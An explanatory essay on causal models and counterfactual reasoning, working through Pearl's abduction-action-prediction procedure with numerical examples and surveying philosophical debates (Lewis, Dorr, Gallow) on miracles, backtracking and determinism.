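# Laws, conditions and counterfactuals: why a causal model that fits the data can still answer what-if questions wrongly

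## Laws, conditions and what-if questions

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. An example is "If the knob had been on low, the steak would have come out rare." Courts rely on such statements when they assign blame, and doctors rely on them when they ask whether a treatment killed a patient or merely failed to save one. To evaluate counterfactuals systematically, researchers use causal models, mathematical descriptions of how some features of a system depend on others. A causal model can match every observation of a system and still give false answers to counterfactual questions about it, because matching the observations does not ensure that the model divides them correctly into fixed rules and changeable facts.

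The steak shows what the division involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill with seven variables. Four of them record what the cook does: whether the gas is connected (1 or 0), where the knob stands (from 0 for off to 3 for high), whether the cook presses the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill. The other three follow by rules:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
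- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The last variable runs from 0 for raw to 3 for well done. If the cook connects the gas, turns the knob to high, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. To find out what would have happened with the knob on low, we change the knob from 3 to 1, leave the other three settings and all three rules as they are, and work down the list. The gas level becomes 1, the flame becomes 1, and the meat is rare.

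That answer depends on first deciding what may vary. If the rules could change along with the knob, a low flame might have cooked the meat to any degree, and the question would have no answer.

### Writing a history as laws and conditions

From here on, a *law* is a rule that yields later or dependent facts from given ones and stays fixed when a what-if question changes the given facts. A *condition* is a given fact that the laws take as input, such as a starting state or a background factor. The grill has three laws and four conditions.

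Write C for the conditions, L for all the laws taken together as one function, and E for the history, meaning the full record of what happened. Then

E = L(C).

For the grill, C is the list (1, 3, 1, 1), and E is that list plus the three values of 3 that follow from it. To answer a what-if question about a condition, we replace C with an altered list C′ and find L(C′). The same notation covers much larger systems, such as the universe, where C might be the state at some early time, L the laws of physics, and E everything that has happened since.

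A *decomposition* divides one observed object into two parts that together reproduce it. Here the object is the history E and the parts are L and C. A history can have many decompositions, and they can imply different answers to what-if questions. For example, an observer who has seen only the one meal might leave out the flame and write the third rule as Meat cooked = Gas knob × Meat on. This rule still fits the meal, since 3 × 1 is 3 and the steak is well done. If nobody had pressed the igniter, the flame would have been 0 and the meat would have stayed raw under the original rules. Under the observer's rules, the meat would have come out well done on a cold grill.

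### Structural causal models

Most formal work on counterfactuals uses a *structural causal model* (SCM): a set of equations, one for each modelled variable, with a probability distribution over background variables. A *background variable*, also called exogenous, is one that the model takes as given and does not explain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop the framework. Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*, gives each equation the form

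xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where xᵢ is the variable that the equation determines, paᵢ stands for the other modelled variables that directly affect it (its "parents"), and uᵢ stands for the background factors that the modeller has left unexplained.

The background variables serve as conditions and the equations serve as laws. Pearl (2013) uses similar terms in *Structural counterfactuals*, describing the background variables as "background conditions for which no explanatory mechanism is encoded" and the mechanisms behind the equations as "'laws,' to be fancy". If the equations contain no loops, a full set of values for the background variables fixes the value of every other variable in the model, just as C fixes E.

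Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these equations have a direction. The variable on the left responds to the variables on the right. With meat on the grill, Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on has the same solutions as Flame = Meat cooked. But read as a law, the second equation would mean that browning the steak with a blowtorch raises the grill's flame. Each equation is also supposed to describe a mechanism that can keep working when another one breaks or changes.

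What counts as a law and what counts as a condition depends partly on the modeller. A larger model could include a cause of the gas being connected, such as whether someone bought a new canister, and the connection would then have its own equation. The modeller can also build a condition into the rules. The grill model has no variable for oxygen because the modeller assumes there is enough to sustain a flame, so the model cannot be used to work out what would have happened in air without oxygen.

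The probability distribution matters when the modeller does not know the conditions, or when the model describes a population. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, treat each complete setting of the background variables as one individual, such as a person or a plot of farmland, or as one situation. One of their small models has a single background variable U and, with its coefficients set to 1, two equations:

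- X = U
- Y = X + U

U takes the value 1 for half the population, 2 for a third and 3 for a sixth. Individuals with U = 1 therefore have X = 1 and Y = 2, those with U = 2 have X = 2 and Y = 4, and those with U = 3 have X = 3 and Y = 6. Even in this tiny model, "what if X were 2?" can mean three different things.

### Seeing, setting and supposing

A person may want to know what to expect on seeing that X has some value, what happens if someone sets X to that value, or what would have happened in this case had X been different. Pearl's 2009 chapter illustrates the difference with a pavement that either rain or a sprinkler can make slippery. The sprinkler runs mainly in spring and summer, and rain falls mainly in autumn and winter.

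Suppose a passer-by sees that the sprinkler is off. This suggests that it is autumn or winter, and so that it has rained, so the pavement is probably slippery anyway. If the passer-by turns the sprinkler off instead, its being off is not evidence about the season, and the chance of a slippery pavement depends on how often it rains over the whole year. Now suppose that on a particular day the sprinkler is on and the pavement is not slippery. Something must be keeping it safe to walk on, perhaps a plastic sheet. The sheet would still have been there had the sprinkler been off, so the pavement would not have been slippery in that case either.

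An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. In an SCM, this means replacing the variable's equation with a fixed value, written do(X = x). On the grill, a cook could pour in kerosene and light it with a match, fixing the flame at 1 regardless of the gas level. The meat would come out rare, but the gas level would stay at 3 because nothing upstream of the flame has changed.

In the two-equation model the three readings give three different numbers:

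- **Seeing X = 2.** Only individuals of type 2 have that value, so Y is 4.
- **Setting X = 2 for everyone.** The first equation gives way to X = 2, and the mix of types stays as it was. Y is 3 for half the population, 4 for a third and 5 for a sixth, which averages about 3.67.
- **Supposing X had been 2 for an individual who in fact had X = 1 and Y = 2.** That individual is of type 1 and would still have been of type 1, so Y would have been 3.

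English grammar marks part of this distinction. Pearl's 2013 paper discusses a pair of sentences from the philosophical literature on conditionals. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did," but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." In the first sentence, Oswald's innocence is new information about a world in which Kennedy is known to be dead. The second is about how the day would have gone if Oswald had not shot, and it leaves open whether Kennedy dies.

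The difference between setting and supposing is easier to miss because both involve a change from outside, but supposing also uses facts about the particular case. Pearl and colleagues consider a driver who chose a surface street over the freeway, took an hour to get home and regretted the choice. The average time of drivers sent down the freeway may be a reasonable estimate of how long the freeway would have taken, but it does not define that time. The driver is asking about that trip at that hour, and the slow drive on the surface street is evidence about the traffic that night.

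The three kinds of question are ranked in what is often called Pearl's causal hierarchy, or the ladder of causation. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, label the levels seeing, doing and imagining, and state that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. This means we cannot in general work out what an intervention would do from records of what happened, or what would have happened in a single past case from the results of interventions. The border between the upper two levels is partly a matter of convention. In Pearl's notation, for example, the average effect of a treatment on the people who actually took it can belong to the third level, while Wu and Wang put it at the second. This difference in classification does not change when the effect can be determined from data.

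### Two tools for comparing models

A quantity is *identifiable* when it has the same value in every model that fits the stated data and assumptions. Pearl's 2009 chapter gives the example of a very large randomised trial in which half the treated patients die, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment may affect nobody, or it may kill the half who would otherwise have lived and save the half who would otherwise have died. Both models fit the trial perfectly and put the effect on the overall death rate at zero, so that effect is identifiable. Whether a patient who died under treatment would have survived without it is not identifiable, even with a larger trial, because the patient would still have died under the first model but would have survived under the second.

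When several models fit the data, one natural response is to prefer the simplest, a rule of thumb known as Occam's razor. One way to define "simplest" exactly is by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in a chosen language, that outputs a given object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them. A million digits from coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, since no program that prints them is likely to be much shorter than one that lists every digit.

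An explanation's complexity depends on the language chosen to describe it. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, switching languages changes all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. One could design a language in which a favoured explanation has the code "0" and every rival needs an enormous program. Any claim that one decomposition is simpler than another therefore assumes a reasonable language, and what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

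### Where the problem comes from

Armstrong and Mindermann considered a machine that tries to learn what a person wants by watching them act. To rule out a shortage of data, they assumed that the machine already knows the person's whole *policy*, the rule giving the action the person takes in each state. The machine must then decompose the policy into a goal (the *reward function*) and a way of pursuing it (the *planner*). They concluded that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to find the right decomposition. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo replied on an online forum that the same reasoning, if it worked, would apply equally to laws and initial conditions, and so would cast doubt on answers to ordinary counterfactuals, such as whether posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch.

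The *intended decomposition* is the one that matches how the system really works or, for a person, the one that people would judge reasonable. The main question in the exchange is whether a preference for simplicity is enough to pick it out, given a complete record of what happened or of what someone would do in every state. If it is not, what else does one need to know or assume, and is that the same for physics as for human wants?

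## Computing a counterfactual in three steps

The what-if question about the grill was easy to answer because all the conditions were visible and the knob was itself a condition, so changing it did not interfere with any law. More often, some conditions are hidden and the question concerns a variable that has its own equation. Pearl's three-step procedure for structural causal models handles both complications. It takes the model as given, so it cannot correct a model that divides laws from conditions incorrectly.

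### The procedure

Let M be an SCM with background variables U, and let e be the evidence about a particular case. To find out what Y would have been if X had been x:

1. **Abduction.** Use e to infer the background variables. If e does not settle their values, replace their original distribution P(U) with P(U | e), their distribution given the evidence.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for X with X = x and leave the other equations alone. Call the modified model Mₓ.
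3. **Prediction.** Run the equations of Mₓ with the background variables from the first step, and read off Y.

"Abduction" is a term from logic for reasoning from an outcome back to what produced it.

The procedure follows from a definition. For a case whose background variables have the known values u, Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, defines the counterfactual as

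Yₓ(u) = the value of Y that Mₓ gives for u.

The actual and hypothetical cases therefore have the same u. When u is uncertain, P(Yₓ = y | e) is the total probability, under P(U | e), of the settings u for which Mₓ gives Y = y.

The subscript in Yₓ distinguishes the hypothetical outcome from the actual one. Pearl and colleagues try to write the question about the driver who spent an hour on the surface street using only the do-notation, and get the expected driving time given do(freeway) and a driving time of one hour. "Driving time" then means both the hour the trip took and the unknown time on the freeway. Writing Y for the actual time and Yₓ for the hypothetical one allows Y to serve as evidence about Yₓ.

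### A student who might have done more homework

Pearl (2014) illustrated the procedure in a talk with a student and three linear equations. With H in place of his Z, they are:

- X = U₁
- H = 0.5X + U₂
- Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U₃

We can read X as the encouragement a student receives, H as the amount of homework done, and Y as the exam score, with 0 as the average for each. The three background variables are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. U₂ covers everything besides encouragement that affects the amount of homework. U₃ covers everything else that affects the score, such as ability or a good night's sleep.

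Suppose a student has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. What would the score have been if H had been 2?

For abduction, we solve each equation for its background variable:

- U₁ = 0.5
- U₂ = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- U₃ = 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75

For action, we replace the second equation with H = 2. For prediction, we run the remaining equations. X is still 0.5, and

Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

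The student would have scored 1.90. U₂ does not appear in the last line because it affects the score only through homework, which we have fixed.

Abduction was simple here because we knew the equations and could solve each one for its background variable. Wu and Wang point out that the procedure needs both, and that this may limit where people can use it.

Linear models also allow a shortcut, which Pearl's 2017 article states as a theorem. Take the best estimate of Y given the evidence, then add the effect of moving H from its best estimate to its hypothetical value:

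expected Y if H had been h = E[Y | e] + τ × (h − E[H | e]).

Here E[Y | e] is the expected value of Y given the evidence, and τ is the total effect on Y of raising H by one unit. For the student, this gives 1.5 + 0.4 × (2 − 1) = 1.90 again. The shortcut works because in a linear model an extra unit of homework adds the same amount to everyone's score. Pearl warns that this assumption may rule out applications to populations whose members respond very differently.

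### What goes wrong without each step

Suppose we skip abduction, keeping X at 0.5 but leaving U₃ at its average of 0. The predicted score with H = 2 is then 0.35 + 0.80 = 1.15, which is lower than the student's actual score of 1.5. More homework seems to have hurt the student, even though homework raises scores in this model. The mistake is comparing the real student, who scored higher than the equations predict with U₃ at 0, to a hypothetical student who did not.

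Abduction assumes that U₃ would have been the same in the hypothetical case. Wu and Wang make this kind of assumption explicit by treating each individual's outcome under each treatment as a fixed quantity, whereas statisticians usually treat it as random. If U₃ were redrawn at random whenever the amount of homework changed, 1.15 would be the right expected score. An SCM instead treats U₃ as a fact about the case, like the plastic sheet on the pavement in the sprinkler example.

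Suppose we skip the action step. With U₁ = 0.5 and U₂ = 0.75, the second equation gives H = 1, so adding H = 2 contradicts it. We could remove the contradiction by raising X to 2.5, but the score would then be 1.75 + 0.80 + 0.75 = 3.30, and most of that increase comes directly from the extra encouragement, not from homework. Replacing the equation for H changes homework without changing anything that came before it. This assumes that the equation for the score still holds after the replacement.

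The prediction step matters most when the change affects several later variables. If X had been 1, homework would have risen to 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 = 1.25, and the score would have been 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.75 = 1.95. Someone who changed X but left homework at its observed value of 1 would get 1.85, and would miss the part of the effect that runs through homework.

The order of the steps also matters. Pearl's 2017 article has an example in which education raises skill, and salary depends on skill but not directly on education. To put numbers on it, let

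- Skill = Education + U₂
- Salary = Skill + U₃

where education, U₂ and U₃ are independent and standard normal. A worker has a skill level of 1. What salary would we expect if the worker's education had been 2? Since salary depends only on skill, it is tempting to answer 1, regardless of education. But the worker's skill is 1 in the actual case, and more education would have raised it. If we use the evidence first, in the original model, our best estimate is that education and U₂ each contributed 0.5 to the worker's skill. With an education of 2, skill would have been 2.5, and so would the expected salary.

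### Why seeing and setting give different answers

The student's 1.90 is one of three answers about H = 2 that we can compute from the homework model. The other two are for a stranger whose homework we observe to be 2 and for a randomly chosen person whose homework we set to 2.

| Question | 0.7X | 0.4H | U₃ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing H = 2 in a stranger | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.36 |
| Setting H = 2 for a random person | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
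| Supposing H had been 2 for the student | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.90 |

The first two rows give expected values, and individual scores would vary around them. The third row gives an exact value because the evidence about the student determines all three background variables.

Homework contributes 0.80 in every row. The differences come from what we can infer about the other causes of the score. A stranger who does a lot of homework has probably had more encouragement than average. To work out how much more, we divide the covariance of X and H, which is 0.5, by the variance of H, which is 0.5² + 1 = 1.25. The result is 0.4, so when H = 2 we expect X to be 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. (The coefficient of H in the equation for the score is also 0.4, but that is a coincidence.) Encouragement then adds 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Knowing that H = 2 doesn't change the expected value of U₃, which is 0.

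When we set someone's homework to 2, the amount of homework is no longer evidence about encouragement. The expected value of X is 0, and the expected score falls to 0.80. A school that estimated the benefit of compulsory homework from the scores of students who already do a lot of it would get 1.36, overstating the benefit by 0.56.

We know that the student's X is 0.5, less than we would guess for a stranger with H = 2. We also know that the student scored 0.75 more than encouragement and homework can explain. Neither of the other questions gives us information about that 0.75.

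### When the evidence leaves several possibilities

Often the evidence fits many settings of the background variables. Suppose we know only that a student scored 1.5. High encouragement, a lot of homework and a high U₃ could explain the score in any combination. The linear shortcut still gives an expected value. Given the score, the expected amount of homework is about 0.65, so the expected score with H = 2 is 1.5 + 0.4 × (2 − 0.65), or about 2.04. This is more than 1.90 because the expected amount of homework is less than 1, so raising it to 2 is a bigger change.

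In a model that is not linear, we may have to go through the settings one by one. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, give a small example from sport. It has three background variables, each of which is 1 or 0 with equal probability: whether a player is fit, whether the player is near the goal, and whether the goalkeeper is fit. There are two laws:

- Shoots = Player fit × Near goal
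- Scores = Player fit × Near goal × Shoots × (1 − Keeper fit)

A coach can see that the player is near the goal but does not know whether the player or the goalkeeper is fit. If the coach sees the player shoot, the player must be fit, so the chance of a goal is 1/2, the chance that the goalkeeper is injured. If the coach instead sets the shot by ordering it, without knowing what the player would have done, there is only an even chance that the player is fit, so the chance of a goal falls to 1/4. If the player did not shoot and the coach supposes that they had, the chance of a goal is 0, because the player must have been injured.

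In the last case the coach still does not know whether the goalkeeper is fit, but this does not affect the answer. It does in another version of the example, where an injured player shoots as well as a fit one:

Scores = Near goal × Shoots × (1 − Keeper fit).

Suppose the coach was looking away and does not know whether the player shot, but knows that the player was near the goal and did not score. What is the chance that a shot would have gone in? Before the coach takes into account that the player did not score, there are four equally likely possibilities.

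| Player | Goalkeeper | What happened | If the player had shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Fit | Shot, no goal | No goal |
| Fit | Injured | Shot, goal | Goal |
| Injured | Fit | No shot, no goal | No goal |
| Injured | Injured | No shot, no goal | Goal |

Abduction rules out the second row, since there was no goal, and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. Action makes the player shoot. Prediction gives a goal only in the last row, so the answer is 1/3. If the coach had skipped abduction, the answer would have been 1/2. The lack of a goal is evidence that the goalkeeper was fit, and raises the probability that he was from 1/2 to 2/3.

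The same calculation works for any model with a finite number of settings. The counterfactual's probability is the total original probability of the settings that produce both the evidence in M and the hypothetical outcome in Mₓ, divided by the total original probability of the settings that produce the evidence in M. Here this is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3.

The coach needs to keep track of whole settings, not just the probability of each background variable. The player's fitness and the goalkeeper's fitness are independent at first. They become linked once the coach knows that there was no goal, because if the goalkeeper was injured, the player must have been injured too. Under the original scoring law, a shot goes in only if the player is fit and the goalkeeper is injured, so a shot would certainly not have gone in. A coach who treated the two as still independent would multiply the 1/3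 chance that the player was fit by the 1/3 chance that the goalkeeper was injured, and wrongly conclude that the shot had a 1/9 chance of going in.

One way to keep the link is to draw the model twice, once for the actual case and once for the hypothetical one, with both copies attached to the same background variables. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) describes this diagram, called a twin network, and extends it to questions that involve more than two cases. For example, a doctor might ask how a patient would have responded to a different dose of one drug, given the dose the patient took and how one of the patient's symptoms responds to a second drug.

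### Hindsight and learning from one's own actions

Wu and Wang describe questions about interventions as typically prospective and questions about counterfactuals as retrospective. A coach deciding whether to order a shot can use only what is known before the shot, while a coach reviewing the match afterwards can also use what happened. That extra information makes a retrospective question hard to test. As Shpitser and Pearl point out, nobody can run an experiment in which the same patient both gets a treatment and goes without it.

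Schulte and Poupart argue that a reinforcement learning agent, which tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to increase them, can answer forward-looking questions without a causal model. The coach could not see the player's fitness, which affected both whether the player shot and whether the shot went in. A player who learns from experience knows whether they are fit and near the goal. For that player, the chance of scoring is 1/2 both after seeing themselves shoot and after setting themselves to shoot. The conditional probability of scoring, which is the share of past shots in that situation that went in, therefore also gives the effect of shooting.

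This depends on the agent knowing what causes its own actions, which people sometimes don't. Schulte and Poupart cite the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim's example of a gambler whose choices depend on how drunk he or she is. They think a computer program is unlikely to have this problem, because its interface defines the inputs that can affect its output.

Even when an agent knows all the causes of its actions, the outcome can reveal something it did not know when it acted. Schulte and Poupart consider a fit player near the goal who passes, and whose team scores a moment later. (For this to happen, the player must sometimes pass at random, as a learning agent does when it explores.) The goal shows that the goalkeeper was injured, and was already injured when the player passed. In hindsight, the probability that a shot at that moment would have gone in is therefore 1, up from 1/2 before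 the goal.

The player cannot get this answer from the record of past shots, which shows that half of all shots from that position go in, averaged over fit and injured goalkeepers. Narrowing the record to shots followed by a goal a moment later would leave no cases, because in this model a shot always ends the team's possession. The player has to reason back from the later goal to the goalkeeper's injury, and then forward from the injury to the outcome of the shot that was never taken. That requires equations that connect the goalkeeper's fitness to both the later goal and the outcome of the shot.

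More experience does not change this, because each attempt shows only the result of the action the agent took, not what another action would have done on the same occasion. Like the death rates in the randomised trial, the success rates of each action may not determine what would have happened in a single case.

An agent that only needs to choose its next action often doesn't need hindsight, and Schulte and Poupart note that hindsight questions have not played a major role in reinforcement learning. Answering such questions can still help an agent learn. In experiments that Schulte and Poupart cite, researchers used a causal model to work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and added the results to its training data. The agent then found a good policy faster.

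## Deciding what to change and what to hold fixed

The action step, do(X = x), replaces the equation for X and leaves everything else alone. In the notation E = L(C), it keeps the conditions C and computes Lₓ(C), where Lₓ is the laws L with that one equation replaced. We could instead keep every equation and change a background variable until X equals x, which means computing L(C′). *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (Gallow, 2021) gives a rule that covers both methods. The rule changes the variable's value directly if it has no equation, like the knob on the grill, and deletes the equation first if it has one, like the student's homework.

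The two methods often agree. The student in the homework model had X = 0.5, U₂ = 0.75 and U₃ = 0.75. If we keep the equation H = 0.5X + U₂ and raise U₂ to 1.75, homework rises to 2 and the score to 1.90, the same answer that do(H = 2) gave. The answers match because U₂ appears only in the homework equation, so the score equation has the same inputs either way.

The methods give the same answer about the effects of X only if some value of the background variable brings X to x and that variable affects the outcome only through X. If U₂ were partly free time, and free time also let the student sleep better, raising U₂ would improve the score through sleep as well as homework, and the answer would be higher than 1.90. The methods also differ in what they imply about events before X. When we change U₂, we suppose that the student had more free time, whereas when we replace the equation, we suppose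 that the student did more homework with the same free time.

A modeller can turn a replaced law into a changed condition by adding a switch. Let K be 1 if the cook pours kerosene on the grill and lights it, and 0 otherwise, and rewrite the rule for the flame:

Flame = (1 − K) × Gas level × Igniter + K.

Setting K to 1 in this larger model does what do(Flame = 1) did in the original. Both models assume the kerosene changes only the rule for the flame. If it also melted the gas hose, the rule for the gas level would change too, and both models would give wrong answers.

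### Laws that survive the change

An equation is *autonomous* if it still holds when other parts of the system change. Many recent writers call this property modularity. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, took the term from the economist Ragnar Frisch and explained it with a car. A driver who runs speed tests on a flat, dry road can find an accurate relation between throttle pressure and the car's top speed. The relation is good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any working part wears out or changes. The laws of thermodynamics and friction are much more autonomous, because they describe some parts of the car regardless of what happens in the others.

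Haavelmo defined autonomy as a matter of degree. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger part of the set of structures that the system might plausibly have. Autonomy therefore depends on which changes we consider, and even a relation that looks basic may follow from more basic ones.

Combining autonomous relations produces what Haavelmo called a *confluent* relation, which is never more autonomous than the relations behind it. In the homework model, substituting the second equation into the third gives

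Y = 0.9X + 0.4U₂ + U₃.

The combined equation fits every student as well as the original equations do. If the school fixes everyone's homework at 2, an extra unit of encouragement adds only 0.7 to the score, because encouragement no longer affects homework. The combined equation still predicts an increase of 0.9.

We can derive infinitely many confluent systems from one original system, and Haavelmo thought that we could not tell them apart by logic alone. We also need knowledge of the real phenomena, and he called the construction of autonomous relations an art. A relation's long record of success is weak evidence that it is autonomous if nothing has disturbed the system. Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor did, from its factual influence in a particular set of data. The slope of the road has a large potential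 influence on a car's speed but no factual influence in tests on flat ground. A model that omits slope can predict speed just as well in those tests, but its predictions will be wrong on hills.

The economist Robert Lucas applied this kind of reasoning to government policy in 1976. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a relation fitted under one policy may fail under another. This is known as the Lucas critique. For a simple illustration, suppose that, in percentages,

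Unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (Inflation − Expected inflation).

For twenty years a central bank aims for 2% inflation. Inflation varies a little around that figure, and people expect 2%. An economist who leaves out expectations will find that the formula Unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × Inflation fits well. According to the formula, raising inflation to 6% would cut unemployment to 3%. But if the bank makes 6% its permanent target, people will come to expect 6%, and unemployment will return to 5%.

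The fitted formula gives the wrong answer for do(Inflation = 6) when the change is a new policy, but it would still be right about a single unexpected month, because expectations would not have had time to adjust. Whether an equation is autonomous enough to use therefore depends on the what-if question.

### When the laws leave no room for a different choice

Unlike a model of a grill, which leaves out the cook who could have turned the knob differently, a model of the whole universe leaves nothing out. Suppose its laws are deterministic, meaning that the laws and the complete state of the world at an early time together settle everything that happens afterwards. Then you could have blinked once more than you did while reading the last sentence only if the distant past had been different or something had violated a law.

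Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, shows that three plausible claims cause the trouble:

- If you had blinked, the distant past would have been the same.
- If you had blinked, the laws would still have held.
- If several things would have been true had you blinked, then whatever follows from them would have been true as well.

If determinism is true, the actual past and the actual laws imply that you did not blink. So the three claims together imply that if you had blinked, you would not have blinked. The philosopher David Lewis rejected the claim about the laws, Dorr rejects the claim about the past, and Gallow rejects the rule for combining them.

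*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis 1979) begins with a method for ordinary cases. We keep history exactly as it was until shortly before the time in question, change just enough to make the supposition true, and then work out what follows under the actual laws. If those laws are deterministic, the change requires a small local violation of them, or "small miracle". If we suppose that you had acted differently, for example, the violation might be somewhere in your brain.

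Lewis includes a short transition period because sudden changes have absurd results. Without one, a match a foot away from the striking surface would have to cross that distance instantly. The operation do(X = x) includes no transition, so the modeller has to allow for one. A blog post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. A dam bursts and sweeps away the cars on a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road, nobody would have died. But if the modeller sets the number of cars on the road to zero and keeps the fact that cars had just driven onto it, the model may also predict an inquiry into the missing cars. The modeller should make the change earlier, so that no cars enter the road.

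Lewis's full theory compares possible worlds by their similarity to ours. Avoiding big, widespread violations of law matters most, followed by matching actual history exactly over as large a region as possible. Avoiding small violations matters less than either. A world that shares our whole past but contains one small violation, or miracle, therefore counts as more similar to ours than a world with no miracle and a different past.

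If one miracle is acceptable, a second might be too. Suppose President Nixon had pressed the button that launches nuclear missiles. A second miracle could have stopped the signal in the wire, leaving a world without a nuclear war, which looks far more like ours. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, notes that the theory then seems to make "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" false. Lewis replied that stopping the signal would not restore an exact match with our world, because Nixon's memory and his fingerprint on the button would remain, and that removing every trace would take a widespread miracle.

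That reply does not help with a more basic objection, which is that an ordinary change of mind should not require a violation of physics. Gallow turns this objection into a bet. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that there are never any miracles, and you must choose one of these:

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Bet A is plainly better. Causal decision theory recommends the option that would bring about the best outcome in expectation. If we accept Lewis's view, that option is B, because B looks better whichever bet you take. On his view, there would have been a miracle if you had chosen differently. If you take A, you win $10 but would have won $11 with B. If you take B, you win $1 but would have won nothing with A.

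A counterfactual *backtracks* if it implies that an earlier time would have been different. People accept some backtracking counterfactuals in conversation. Lewis borrows an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still angry. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis allows both conclusions in suitable contexts but treats the first, which holds the quarrel fixed, as the standard one.

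Dorr argues that under determinism even standard counterfactuals backtrack. On his view, if you had blinked, the laws would still have held and history would have been different all the way back, but only microscopically until shortly before the blink. Lewis doubted that such histories exist, since small differences tend to grow quickly into large ones. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, later states depend continuously on the initial state. So for any finite stretch of history and any margin of error, some slightly different initial state would keep the world within that margin of its actual course throughout. Because small differences can grow quickly, the histories that stay very close to ours until just before a roulette wheel spins should include at least one for each number the ball could land on.

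Some suppositions require bigger changes to the past. For a large comet to have hit Washington yesterday, it would have had to follow a different path for perhaps weeks or years. Dorr suggests that we can still hold the approximate history of the Earth fixed, though some very unlikely events would then have to keep astronomers from noticing the comet.

Critics also worry that if the past would have been different had you blinked, your blink would have caused something in the past. Dorr answers that Lewis's transition period already makes the recent past depend on the present, so defenders of both views must deny that such dependence is always causation. Gallow's bet is harder to answer, because the reasoning that favoured B on Lewis's view also favours B on Dorr's if "no miracle" is replaced with "the initial conditions were as they actually were".

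Gallow wants to hold both the past and the laws fixed, and uses two causal models that cannot be combined. One has a variable for your choice and another for whether there is a miracle. Your choice does not influence miracles, so if you had chosen differently, there would still have been none. The second model has variables for your choice and the initial conditions. Your choice does not influence the initial conditions either, so they would have been the same. In each version of the bet, A is now the better option.

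To conclude that the laws and the past would *both* have been the same if the choice had been different, we would need a single model with variables for the initial conditions, whether a miracle occurs, and the choice. Gallow rules this out because a correct model must allow every combination of values, and only one choice is possible given the actual initial conditions and no miracles.

Gallow supports this restriction with the example of a coin that you could have tossed but did not. You couldn't make it land heads or make it land tails, but you did control whether it landed on neither, because you could leave it in your pocket. So facts that you don't control individually can combine into one that you do.

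A drawback of Gallow's theory is that it doesn't determine how to bet on the combined claim that there are no miracles *and* the initial conditions were the actual ones. Gallow accepts this and thinks it unclear which bet is rational. The blog post's objection is that, under the theory, you should accept a deal on the laws and then a deal on the initial conditions, but the theory doesn't determine whether you should accept a single deal that combines them.

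Another objection in the post is more damaging. Suppose the laws contain a constant that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. Given the actual initial conditions, if the constant is 1, a certain disaster happens and you decline to bet that it never did. If the constant is 0, there is no disaster and you take the bet. Now suppose a causal model has variables for your choice, the initial conditions, and whether the laws have this general form, but not for the value of the constant. These variables can take any combination of values, and the post argues that the model also meets Gallow's other requirements. If we change your choice and hold the other variables fixed, only the history without the disaster remains. The theory then implies that if you had bet that the disaster never happened, you would have won.

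Which of these views is right matters little for most practical questions. Lewis changes a law locally and Dorr changes the initial conditions, but both leave the relevant history almost untouched until shortly before the choice. Like the two ways of raising the student's homework, the two views agree about the effects of a choice if their changes influence those effects only through the choice. They disagree when the question is about the laws or the distant past, as in Gallow's bets.

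### Four readings of a judge's instruction

Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, has used an imaginary murder trial to describe four readings of "if things had been different". A journalist giving evidence blurts out that the defendant took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he had not. The four readings differ on what exactly a juror should suppose.

On the *causal* reading, the juror sets "took part in the brawl" to false and cuts its links to whatever caused it. Armstrong's juror still has to explain why the journalist and the judge spoke as they did, and the best remaining explanation may be a conspiracy to frame the defendant, which suggests that he is innocent. The judge surely did not mean that. The problem is that the juror uses the testimony as evidence *after* changing the model. In the three-step procedure, the juror would first use it to infer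 what actually happened, and then remove the brawl. The journalist would then have had nothing to blurt out, so the juror would not need to suppose a conspiracy.

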